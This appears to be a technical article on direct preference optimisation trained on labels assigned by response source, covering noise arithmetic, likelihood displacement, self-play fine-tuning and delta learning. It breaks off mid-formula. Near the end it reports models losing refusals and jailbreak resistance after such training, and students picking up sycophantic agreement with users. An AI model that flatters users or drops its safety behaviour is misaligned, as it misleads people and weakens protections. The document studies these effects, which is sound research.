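# Direct preference optimisation when the chosen response may not be the better one

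## How DPO uses a pair, and what happens when the label is wrong

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the model favour the chosen one relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO drops the scoring model and needs only the labelled pairs.

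DPO is usually described as training on pairs of responses that somebody has compared. Developers can also skip the comparison and label each pair by where its responses came from, for example by treating a person's response as chosen and a model's as rejected. These labels cost almost nothing, but some are wrong because the model sometimes writes the better response. The amount and kind of harm a wrong label does depend on how the DPO loss uses the pair.

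### From a preference to a loss

A language model generates a response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the policy, written π. Preference training usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. SFT does not compare responses, so it cannot indicate that an example is poor. The base model is the model just before preference training.

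Comparisons enter through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

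Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. The inverse formula converts a preference probability p into a score gap, log(p/(1−p)), called the log-odds. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

RLHF estimates r from comparisons and then looks for the policy that solves

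$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, which stays frozen during training and is normally the base model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The estimated reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was learned from, and without the penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

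This problem has an exact solution on paper. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential in the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The difficulty is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. DPO gets around it with a piece of algebra. Solving the equation for the reward gives

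$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains the policy and the reference model and no separate reward. One can then fit the policy directly to the labels by maximum likelihood, much as one would fit any classifier.

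The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if the policy has made the response more likely than the reference model does, and negative if less likely. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The margin m is the implicit reward of y⁺ minus that of y⁻, and the DPO loss on a pair is a function of m only:

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

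Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response about 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of 2) and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. The calculation doesn't include the quality of either text. The loss can also fall when both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected one's probability drops by a larger factor.

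### Who or what supplies the label

In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, every label came from a judge, meaning a person or model that looks at the responses themselves. People compared summaries of Reddit posts and the closing replies in Anthropic's collection of 170,000 dialogues. A sentiment classifier decided which of two film review continuations was more positive. Reward models that score general quality can also serve as judges, as can language models that read two answers and pick the better one.

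Judges also make mistakes. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people compare the same summaries, two raters agreed 65% of the time in a comparison between two strong systems and 87% of the time where one system was plainly weaker. Raters seem to disagree mostly when the responses are close in quality, which is also when a mistake does the least harm.

A source label involves no judge. The rule that assigns it exists before the text does. Three such rules are in use:

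- An example response from an SFT dataset is chosen, and the model's own answer to the same prompt is rejected. Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, describe and modify, repeats this over several rounds with fresh outputs from the model.
- A larger and a smaller model answer the same prompt, and the larger model's answer is chosen, as in delta learning.
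- One model answers twice, once under a favourable prompt (an instruction to be careful and honest, for instance) and once under an unfavourable one, and the favourable prompt's output is chosen.

Each rule may well be right on average, but its mistakes aren't limited to pairs of similar quality. If a dataset's example response breaks off halfway or answers a different question, the rule still marks it as chosen, even if the other response is much better.

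A pair can be a poor training example in three ways. In a reversed pair, the chosen response is the worse one. In a tied pair, the two responses are equally good, so there is no right label. In an ambiguous pair, the label does not show which difference between the responses is the reason for the preference, and this can happen even when the label is correct.

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. A person answers correctly in two plain sentences, and the model answers in five bullet points, one of which claims that the sky reflects the sea. The person's answer is labelled as chosen, and it is the better one. It is also shorter, has no bullet points and was written by a human, and the label fits each of these differences as well as it fits the difference in accuracy. On the next prompt, the person gets the facts wrong and the model gets them right, but the person's answer is again labelled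 as chosen. The chosen answer is now the less accurate one, but it still differs from the model's answer in length, layout and authorship in the same way as before.

Bradley–Terry allows only two outcomes, so it has no outcome for a tie. A tie corresponds to a preference probability of 0.5, which a label in a DPO dataset cannot express. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses this gap. The problem is easy to overlook with a source label, because no judge had the chance to report that the two answers were equally good.

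### How hard a wrong pair pushes

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient. The bracket sets the direction, which is to raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.12 when the margin is 2, 0.5 when the margin is 0, and 0.88 when the margin is −2. The weight is therefore small for pairs that the policy already orders as labelled and large for pairs that it orders the other way. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weight important because the model could degenerate without it.

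At the start of training, the policy is normally identical to the reference model. Every implicit reward and every margin is then zero, so every pair has a weight of one half, whether its label is correct or reversed. Swapping the labels of a pair at m = 0 only flips the sign of the bracket, so a correct pair and a reversed copy of it contribute equal and opposite gradients, which cancel.

Let ε be the flip rate, the probability that a label is the reverse of the true preference, and suppose that flips are random. In a simple account of the first steps of training, a share 1 − ε of the labels pushes the policy in the right direction and a share ε pushes it in the opposite direction, which leaves 1 − 2ε of the push that clean labels would give. With ε = 0.3, that is 40%, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

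Reversed pairs gain influence relative to correct ones as training goes on. Suppose the policy has learnt from the correct pairs to prefer better answers in general, with a typical margin of 2 in favour of the response that is really better. Correct pairs now have a weight of 0.12, while reversed pairs, whose margin as labelled is −2, have a weight of 0.88. With 30% of labels flipped, the reversed pairs have about three times the total weight of the correct ones (0.3 × 0.88 against 0.7 × 0.12). This happens because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels the policy disagrees with, whether or not those labels are right. The typical margin then shrinks until the two totals are equal, at a margin of about 0.85.

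### Where the margin settles

One can work out the balance point for any mixture of labels. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write the DPO loss in what they call its population form, where each pair counts both ways round, in proportion to how often raters prefer one response to the other. If a share q of the labels favours response A over response B, and m now stands for A's implicit reward minus B's, the expected loss on the pair is

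$$-\,q \log \sigma(m) \;-\; (1-q) \log \sigma(-m)$$

The slope of the expected loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = q. At that point the margin equals the log-odds of the observed preference, log(q / (1 − q)).

If 90% of careful raters would prefer A and ε is 0.3, a label favours A either when the rater prefers A and the label is not flipped (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) or when the rater prefers B and the label is flipped (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). The observed preference for A is therefore 0.66. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20, and the log-odds of 0.66 are also 0.66, by coincidence, after rounding. So the fitted margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66, less than a third of what it should be.

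| Flip rate ε | Observed preference for A | Fitted margin (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Flipping just one label in ten removes almost a third of the margin. But the margin keeps its sign as long as ε is below 0.5, so the policy still prefers the better response, but too weakly.

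How weakly depends on β, because the policy's log-ratios are the margin divided by β. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 means that the odds of A against B have risen by a factor of 9¹⁰, roughly 3.5 billion, relative to the reference model. At a margin of 0.66 the factor is about 760. (The large figures are less strange than they look: a response of 200 tokens reaches the billions through a shift of about a tenth in the log-probability of each token.)

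All of this assumes many independent labels for the same pair, but preference datasets seldom have them. Typically each pair has one hard label, which records the preferred response but not the strength of the preference. The observed preference for that pair is then 1, whatever the true one may be, and the log-odds of 1 are infinite. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and no finite margin minimises it.

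Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if A beats B every time in the data, the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero. This holds at every strength of the KL penalty, β, because an infinite margin divided by any β is still infinite. In their example, a true preference of 0.8 looks like 1 in a small sample, so the data exaggerate the preference but get its direction right. If the pair is reversed, the same arithmetic pushes the probability of the better response towards zero.

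RLHF uses the same Bradley–Terry model but seems to suffer less. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is because its separate reward model underfits the preference data. Developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite rewards that hard labels imply, and the policy trained on its scores stays nearer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. They propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a finite target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared loss discourages the policy's log-ratios from moving far from the reference model's, whereas the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) still presents IPO as a guard against overfitting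 in methods built on Bradley–Terry. The finite target limits the damage from a reversed pair, but the pair still moves the policy in the wrong direction.

The margin would become infinite only if training never stopped, and in practice it stops, often after one or a few passes over the data. Pairs also share the model's parameters, so a policy that cannot memorise individual pairs has to treat similar ones alike, and the labels of similar pairs average out roughly as in the table. Real training is somewhere between memorising each pair and averaging across similar ones. Longer training and larger models probably shift it towards memorising, where each reversed pair does its full damage.

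Relabelling a pair doesn't help when the label is based on the source of each response, because the rule produces the same label every time. With human raters, a developer who distrusts a label can ask four more people, and if one of the five disagrees, the observed preference drops from 1 to 0.8. With source labels, errors can only average out across different pairs, and only if the errors in those pairs differ from one another.

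### When the label tracks something other than quality

Ambiguity in the label has two common causes. The label may reflect authorship, length or style instead of quality, or the two responses may be so similar that the label distinguishes very little.

Authorship is the clearest case, because distinguishing it is the stated goal of self-play fine-tuning. Alami and colleagues describe each round as training a new model to tell the previous model's responses from human-written ones, until the two are indistinguishable. Every label in such a dataset correctly records who wrote each response, but some are wrong as judgments of quality, which is how the Bradley–Terry derivation treats them.

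A rough calculation shows why a consistent difference in style can matter more than an inconsistent difference in quality. Suppose the chosen response is better in 70% of pairs and worse in 30%, and that the rejected response always has bullet points while the chosen one never does. At the start of training, the push towards better answers is 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 40% of full strength, while the push away from bullet points is at full strength. Real features differ in size and do not add up so neatly, but the direction of the effect is hard to avoid. A feature that always separates the two sources pushes training in the same direction in every pair, including those where the chosen response is worse. The flip rate alone therefore understates the problem with source labels, because it measures how much the quality signal has shrunk but not the strength of the signals competing with it.

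Length also affects the loss because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small changes add up faster in a long response. Changing every token's log-probability by 0.01 changes the total by 4 for a 400-token response, but by only 1 for a 100-token response. If one source usually writes longer responses than the other, much of the margin can come from slight changes in the token probabilities of the longer responses.

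Model judges also have such biases. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked only which summary was better, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Human raters preferred the DPO summaries to those of a rival method 58% of the time, while GPT-4 with this simple prompt preferred them 47% of the time. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, the figure for GPT-4 rose to 54%. These results are not direct evidence about source labels, but they show an advantage of having a judge, since a user who notices the bias can reword the question. With a source rule, the user would have to change the sources or edit the responses.

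### When both responses become less likely

Several groups have observed that DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Heavy overlap between the responses, the second cause of ambiguity, can produce this effect. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, whatever probability the pair loses must go to other responses.

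*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can make the DPO loss arbitrarily low by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the starting point for the paper's plots of the loss. If training moves these to 0.2 and 0.001, the chosen response becomes half as likely, but the margin still rises because the rejected response becomes a hundred times less likely. The total probability of all other responses grows from 0.5 to about 0.8.

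The loss can fall whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely, which leaves open why training makes it less likely. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to an imbalance between two gradients. With respect to the probabilities themselves, the gradient for the rejected response is larger than the gradient for the chosen one by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected probability. As the rejected response becomes rare, its gradient grows very large and the chosen response's gradient shrinks. They argue that the chosen response then becomes less likely along with the rejected one because the two share many tokens and patterns.

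The exploding gradient appears when one differentiates the loss with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, as in the gradient formula above, the two pushes are always equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows. The imbalance describes the shape of the loss well, but by itself it does not show that the parameters receive ever larger updates. The argument therefore has to rely more on its point about shared tokens and patterns.

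Yan and colleagues also trained a toy policy with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never occurred in any pair. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell, and probability shifted to the two unseen responses. The effect was mildest when the policy was already likely to produce both responses in each pair. Self-play data don't meet that condition in the early rounds, because a person wrote the chosen response and the model generated only the rejected one. When a larger and a smaller outside model generate the pair, the policy may be unlikely to produce either response.

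When the same token occurs in both responses in similar contexts, one side of the loss pushes its probability up and the other pushes it down, so the two gradients nearly cancel. The method in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same observation. The remaining gradient comes from the differences between the responses, and it is not guaranteed to raise the chosen response's absolute probability.

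Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A language model condenses the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by how well that token's own vector lines up with it. If the pair is "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Picture a single scale from refusal to assent, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, a step towards assent. Moving the hidden embedding by that step changes the scores of the three tokens by −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", just as the label requires, and both have lost to "Yes". (The picture leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which help the chosen token somewhat.)

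Their experiments support this. They gave each of three small open models a short round of SFT on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with a one-word answer. The figures below are averages over ten runs, measured at the point of the largest drop.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Other tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
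| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The probability of the chosen token fell in every case. When the two tokens in the pair were opposites, the drop was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same answer, but when they were near-synonyms, part of it went to the opposite answer. Neither label noise nor conflict between examples can explain the drop, since all the labels were correct by construction and each dataset was a single pair.

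For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that depends on the model. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

and a high score means that the model represents the two responses in much the same way. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score, and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher the subset's score, the more probability the chosen responses lost. In the subsets with the lowest scores the chosen responses gained. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, predicted nothing of the kind. That is awkward for the simple story about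 shared words: two responses can differ in nearly every word and still be close as far as the model is concerned, and the reverse is possible too.

Pairs with high scores also often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the first half of the formula. Self-play labels would produce such pairs if the model writes longer responses than the people in the SFT dataset.

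Displacement is often benign. DPO has improved many models at following instructions, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the lost probability in such settings mostly goes to responses about as good as the chosen ones. But they found a serious failure when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not, with refusals preferred. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, which left them tied on the quality being trained. After DPO training, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop.

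In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a reward model to break the ties. The results were similar when they broke the ties at random. No better label was available for a tied pair of this kind, and the harm came from using the pair at all, rather than from the reward model picking the wrong refusal too often.

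## The view that ordering by source is right often enough

Supporters of plain source labels accept that some pairs are reversed. They argue that training sums the updates from many thousands of pairs, and that the wrong updates are too few and too scattered to change the direction of the total. If so, a developer can use the cheap labels without correcting them or adding a judge.

### The averaging argument

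Suppose the gap in quality is the same in every pair, and let q = 1 − ε be the share of pairs whose chosen response is the better one. At the start of training, randomly flipped labels then reduce the average gradient to 1 − 2ε = 2q − 1 times its value with correct labels, or 0.4 times at q = 0.7. More data can make up for this reduction.

How much more data it takes depends on the noise. Each pair's gradient also reflects topic, wording and other accidents that have nothing to do with quality. Over n pairs the useful part of the sum grows in proportion to n, and the accidental part in proportion to √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to (2q − 1)√n. A noisy dataset therefore needs 1/(2q − 1)² times as many pairs as a clean one to reach the same ratio. (This assumes that the accidental variation in a single pair is much larger than its push towards quality, which is realistic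 for a model with billions of parameters.)

| Share rightly ordered, q | Signal left, 2q − 1 | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 100 |

These multiples may well cost less than a judge down to about q = 0.7. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of having GPT-4o score the responses for one open preference dataset at roughly $10,000.

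Real gaps differ in size, so the average signed gap replaces 2q − 1. Suppose 70% of pairs are correctly ordered, with a gap of 1. If the reversed pairs are near-ties with a gap of 0.4, the average is 0.7 − 0.12 = 0.58, higher than the 0.4 that 2q − 1 gives. If the reversed pairs have a gap of 2, because their chosen responses break off or miss the question, the average is only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

The argument also requires labelling errors to be unrelated to the content of the prompts and responses. Suppose three quarters of the pairs have factual prompts and the rest have creative ones, and the labels are right in 85% of the factual pairs and 25% of the creative pairs. Overall q is still 0.7. But on creative prompts 2q − 1 is −0.5, so training pushes the model, in expectation, towards worse writing, and does so more reliably with a larger dataset.

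### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN as a game between two players, both of them versions of the same model. Each round has three steps:

1. The opponent, which is the model from the previous round, answers the prompts in an SFT dataset.
2. The main player is a scoring function f. Training widens the gap between the score of the dataset's example response and the score of the opponent's response.
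3. The next opponent is the policy that earns the highest scores under f, less a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from the old opponent.

The third step is the RLHF objective with f as the reward and the old model as the reference, so its solution is the old model's distribution multiplied by exp(f/λ) and rescaled. Chen and colleagues choose f to be λ log(π/π_t), where π_t is the old model and π the new one. With that choice the solution is π itself: the trained main player is already the next opponent, and the steps collapse into a single loss,

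$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+ \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here y⁺ is the example response and y⁻ is a sample from π_t. If ℓ is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), this is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and last round's model as the reference.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when the model's distribution matches that of the example data. If the two distributions are equal, the chosen and rejected responses are two draws from the same source, so the expected margin is zero whatever the new model is. Because ℓ is convex, the expected loss then can't fall below ℓ(0), which is the current model's loss. They also show that if the distributions differ, for some value of λ the current model does not minimise the loss.

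The proof shows where training stops but doesn't guarantee that training gets there. For the logistic loss, the exact solution of one round multiplies each response's old probability π_t by (p_data/π_t)^(1/λ), where p_data is its probability in the example data, and then rescales. At λ = 1, the model matches the example distribution after one round. At λ = 0.1, a response twice as likely in the data as under the model gains a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling, which is a large overshoot. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a larger λ as the model gets close to the data.

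This argument does not involve quality, so whether SPIN's labels favour the better response depends entirely on the dataset. A fixed set of examples therefore limits how good the model can become, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the model already writes better than the examples, SPIN should make it worse. The training signal also fades as the two sources become hard to tell apart, which later variants of SPIN try to fix.

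The published scores are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B after SFT and reused 50,000 prompts from its SFT dataset. Over four rounds, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. Further SFT on the full dataset added less than one point. This contrast still matters because it shows that example responses can be useful in comparisons even when a model has little left to gain from imitating them.

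It is weaker evidence about human examples than the method's description suggests. OpenAI's models generated the dialogues in the dataset, UltraChat, so the chosen responses came from stronger models than the one being trained. The ordering was probably right more often than it would be for examples by ordinary human writers.

### Learning from one weak model's lead over another

Self-play needs example responses that are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues propose that preference training can work without them. Their delta learning hypothesis states that some natural preference pairs can lift a model above the level of the chosen response, even when that response is no better than what the model can already produce and SFT on it fails to help or does harm. The model learns from the difference between the two responses, the "delta".

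The first test of this counted the bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model began to turn nearly every word into a heading. With the order reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and with three headings on both sides it hardly changed (6.1). So DPO can move a model far beyond both responses in a pair, but the loss does not set a point at which the change should stop.

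The next test concerned general quality and used noisy labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It fell to 63.2 when the order was reversed, and to 62.7 after SFT on the model's own answers. The differences are small, but they are in the predicted directions.

Geng and colleagues ran their main experiment at a realistic scale, using Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models built on Llama 3. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8B model's checkpoint from just before preference training. The standard Tülu 3 preference data contain responses from models as large as 72B, judged by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, but replaced every chosen response with one from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected response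 with one from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, without having a model compare the two.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B (source of chosen responses) | Tülu-3-8B-SFT (start) | After DPO, 3B over 1.5B | After DPO, Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| MATH | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
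| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 87.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
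| Average | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The unjudged pairs did as well as the judged ones on average, but some rows support the hypothesis more than others. On MATH, the 3B model scores twice as high as the student, so its answers there were strong data in their own right. IFEval supports the hypothesis most clearly, because the chosen responses came from a weaker model and the student still gained 7.3 points. With Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B, both sources were far below the student on average, and the student's average still rose by 2.1 points. A second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, went from 50.0 to 55.0 on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs and to 54.8 on its own judged preference data. Using larger models on both sides does not guarantee a gain, since two of the 21 Qwen pairings that Geng and colleagues tried, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than before.

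In a direct test of the size rule, GPT-4o relabelled the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, and its labels matched the rule's on 80.5% of them. If GPT-4o were always right, the size labels would keep 61% of the clean signal by the averaging formula. Training on the GPT-4o labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size labels, so changing a fifth of the labels brought no overall gain. There may have been enough data for the errors to average out, or GPT-4o may have introduced about as many errors as it fixed. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

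The exception to this rough equality was AlpacaEval 2, where the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did clearly worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's bias towards longer responses was responsible, since that model's answers were about 200 characters longer and the benchmark corrects for length. The size rule favoured shorter responses. Its chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and its rejected ones 777, probably because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

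### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each model is a direction in a d-dimensional space and sorts inputs into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Two teachers label random inputs, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label to the weaker one's.

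When the teachers agree, the two gradients cancel and the pair has no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along θ_c − θ_r, the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker one's, both scaled to length one. The stronger teacher's direction has the larger component along the true direction, so the difference has a positive component along the true direction even if both teachers are worse than the student. Subtracting also cancels errors that the teachers share.

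Errors that they don't share remain, and can do harm. Write α_c, α_r and α_0 for the cosine of the angle between the truth and the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. Training improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle \;>\; 0$$

where e_0 is the part of the student's direction at right angles to the truth, and e_Δ is the same part of the teachers' difference. The first term is the useful signal. The second is large when the teachers' difference reinforces mistakes that the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the second term is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and random teachers at 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs help once d exceeds 2,000.

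In that example the teachers disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the stronger one is right in about 61% of the disagreements. The student can therefore still learn when nearly 40% of the pairs on which the teachers disagree are flipped. But by the same geometry, typical teachers of this strength can only take the student from 80% to about 80.2% at best. Training far beyond that point lowers it towards 57%, because the student ends up pointing almost entirely along the teachers' difference. The theorem supports the direction of the effect but does not explain the six-point gain on Tülu. It also assumes random teachers, which is the geometric form of the averaging argument's condition that errors be unrelated.

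### Where the result has held and where it has not

Other developers have since found the same contrast between imitating responses and comparing them. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that more SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, while pairing the same traces with poorer responses gave a useful signal. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), SFT on the outputs of a 7B reasoning model degraded the student, but the experiments support delta learning with those outputs preferred to a 3B model's. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to search agents. It trained a separate small set of weights on each of several weak-over-weaker pairs and merged them, which improved Qwen3-8B by 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search. The best single pair accounted for 4.7 and 3.0 of those points.

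Ordering by source may be wrong for a whole topic, and Geng and colleagues conjecture that this happened with safety in their experiments. After training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, the student's average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model is itself less resistant than the 1.5B one (57.6 against 71.1), so the labels may have favoured the less safe responses. But resistance also fell to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data, so the prompts may explain much of the drop. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports another side effect, in which a student can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from larger-over-smaller pairs on neutral data.

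*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to this view. The researchers took the preference prompts for a 1B OLMo 2 model and built several new datasets, each with responses from one larger and one smaller model. The original data, which used many models and a judge, raised the 1B model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The new datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models were trained on pairs with Qwen3-4B's response as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. Three got worse, and the rest stayed level or gained much less than they did from the judged data.

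They blame consistent differences in style between the two sources, and work out how well such a difference predicts the label. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and p_r of the smaller one's, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

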